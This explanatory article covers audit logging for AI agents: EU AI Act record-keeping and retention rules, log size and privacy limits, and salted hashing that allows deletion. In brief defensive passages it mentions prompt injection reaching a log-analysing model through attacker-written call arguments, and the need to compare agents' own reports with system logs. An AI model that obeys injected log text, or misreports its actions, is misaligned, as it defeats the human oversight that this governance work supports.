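Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it goes on sale, and to monitor its operation.

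Articles 19 and 26 set how long companies must keep these logs. Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

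Many agents fall outside these rules. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and those built into products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants very likely is. Surapani and colleagues note that even in a listed field, a system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision's outcome. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

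The duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the fields listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

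artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates for the logging duty itself. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendments also clarify a grace period under Article 111(2), which concerns systems already in use.

A log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack much of what the refund record contains. The Act sets out what logs must make possible, but for most systems it does not list the fields they need. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to datenschutz notizen, logs for these systems must include the period of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A provider of an agent that ranks applicants would have to decide whether to record the rule version and the delegation chain.

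Six months can also be too short for an investigation. The thieves who later stole Drift's tokens entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, but Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. A log entry from early March, kept for six months, would have expired within weeks of that notice. Microsoft's pay-as-you-go audit service has a standard retention period of 180 days for records of other companies' AI applications, which is shorter than the legal minimum because six calendar months last at least 181 days. A deployer that relied on this service for a high-risk system would have to copy the records elsewhere before they expired.

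### How much to record, and who can use it

The six agencies recommend comprehensive logging by default, with a unified log for exchanges between agents and readable entries for tool use. They also want organisations to log every change to an agent's identity or privileges, and to compare agents' own reports with system logs. But they warn that these logs become very large, and that much of the content may be repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight.

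Much of the repetition comes from how agents work. The model receives its working text again at every step, with the latest result added. If each of n steps adds c characters and the log stores the whole text each time, it stores

c + 2c + … + nc = c·n(n + 1)/2

characters, compared with c·n if it stores each addition once. For a task with 200 steps, the full version is about 100 times as large and contains no extra information. A log can instead store each piece of text once and refer to it by its fingerprint, which is one way to follow the agencies' advice to save storage without losing critical information.

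Auditors still have to read the log, even when it stores less. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. This works if the summaries still identify every item the agent read. An entry such as "read 40 calendar events" would not let an investigator discover that the agent had inferred a planned takeover from individually harmless items.

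The agencies advise combining automated analysis with human review. If a language model does the automated analysis, it will read text that attackers may have written, because the log contains the arguments of refused calls. The model should therefore have read-only access to the log and no tools for sending anything out.

Many organisations that have given agents more freedom cannot audit them fully. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The sponsor appears to be Illumio, which sells software for restricting access between systems, since one of its vice-presidents interprets the results. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. While 84 per cent claimed they could see how AI systems access data, only 49 per cent said they could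 see and audit every action an agent takes.

Seventy per cent of the organisations have dropped some human approvals and 51 per cent cannot audit every action. These figures add up to 121 per cent, so at least 21 per cent of the organisations must fall into both groups, and the overlap could be as high as 51 per cent. The 49 per cent who said they could audit every action may be an overestimate, since it is based on what respondents believe. In July 2025, a Copilot customer could have sincerely claimed to have a complete audit log and been wrong.

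A company that sells access controls stands to gain from such findings, and the survey does not show that missing logs caused any incidents. Still, the drop from 84 to 49 per cent when the question became more specific suggests that "visibility" often means a general overview, which would not be enough to reconstruct one refund.

### Limits on the log itself

A full log copies much of the sensitive data that need-to-know is meant to contain. If the refund agent's log includes the whole complaint, it may contain the customer's address and perhaps their reason for needing the lamp, such as poor eyesight. Clearing the agent's working text after the ticket closes does not remove this copy. An intruder who reached the log could learn about thousands of customers and might find passwords too, as the Drift thieves found tokens in Cloudflare's support cases.

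Microsoft's audit log for Copilot identifies each prompt and response by number but does not include the text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons for leaving it out. Letting every administrator with access to the log read employees' prompts would be a serious breach of privacy, and an intruder with one administrator's account could collect a large amount of company data. The text is stored elsewhere, and investigators need a separate permission to read it, as Bertram (2026) explains in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*.

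Need-to-know also applies to auditors. Most investigations can begin with records of who accessed which file and when, and only a few require the conversation. An audit also requires a record of who reads the log. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two new kinds of audit event that record who opens Microsoft's compliance tools. Someone has to review these events, preferably a person who does not use the tools.

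The company also has to limit what it uses the log for. A log kept to investigate incidents shows how quickly E27 handles complaints and how often E27 rejects the agent's proposals. A manager who wants to use the log to decide on bonuses is using it for a new purpose, which the company has to justify under the GDPR.

Courts may also demand the log. As Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out, a record that Copilot consulted certain files could lead the other side in a lawsuit to request those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. This gives companies a reason to record less, but a company with an incomplete log can't show that an agent never opened a disputed file.

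Different parts of a record can have different retention periods. The shop might delete the text of a complaint after a month or two and keep the operation, rule, decision and result for much longer. If the system is high-risk, the shop would first have to check which parts the six-month minimum covers.

Deleting text seems to conflict with a hash chain, since removing anything from an entry changes its fingerprint. The shop can avoid this by storing the text x outside the chain and putting only its fingerprint in the entry, in the form

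H(s ‖ x),

where s is a long random number stored with the text. When the time comes, the shop deletes both x and s. The chain remains intact, and an auditor can still see that a text existed. Without s, short or predictable texts would be easy to recover. There are only 5,001 possible refunds from 0 to 50 euros in whole cents, so anyone could compute the fingerprint of each one and find the match almost instantly.
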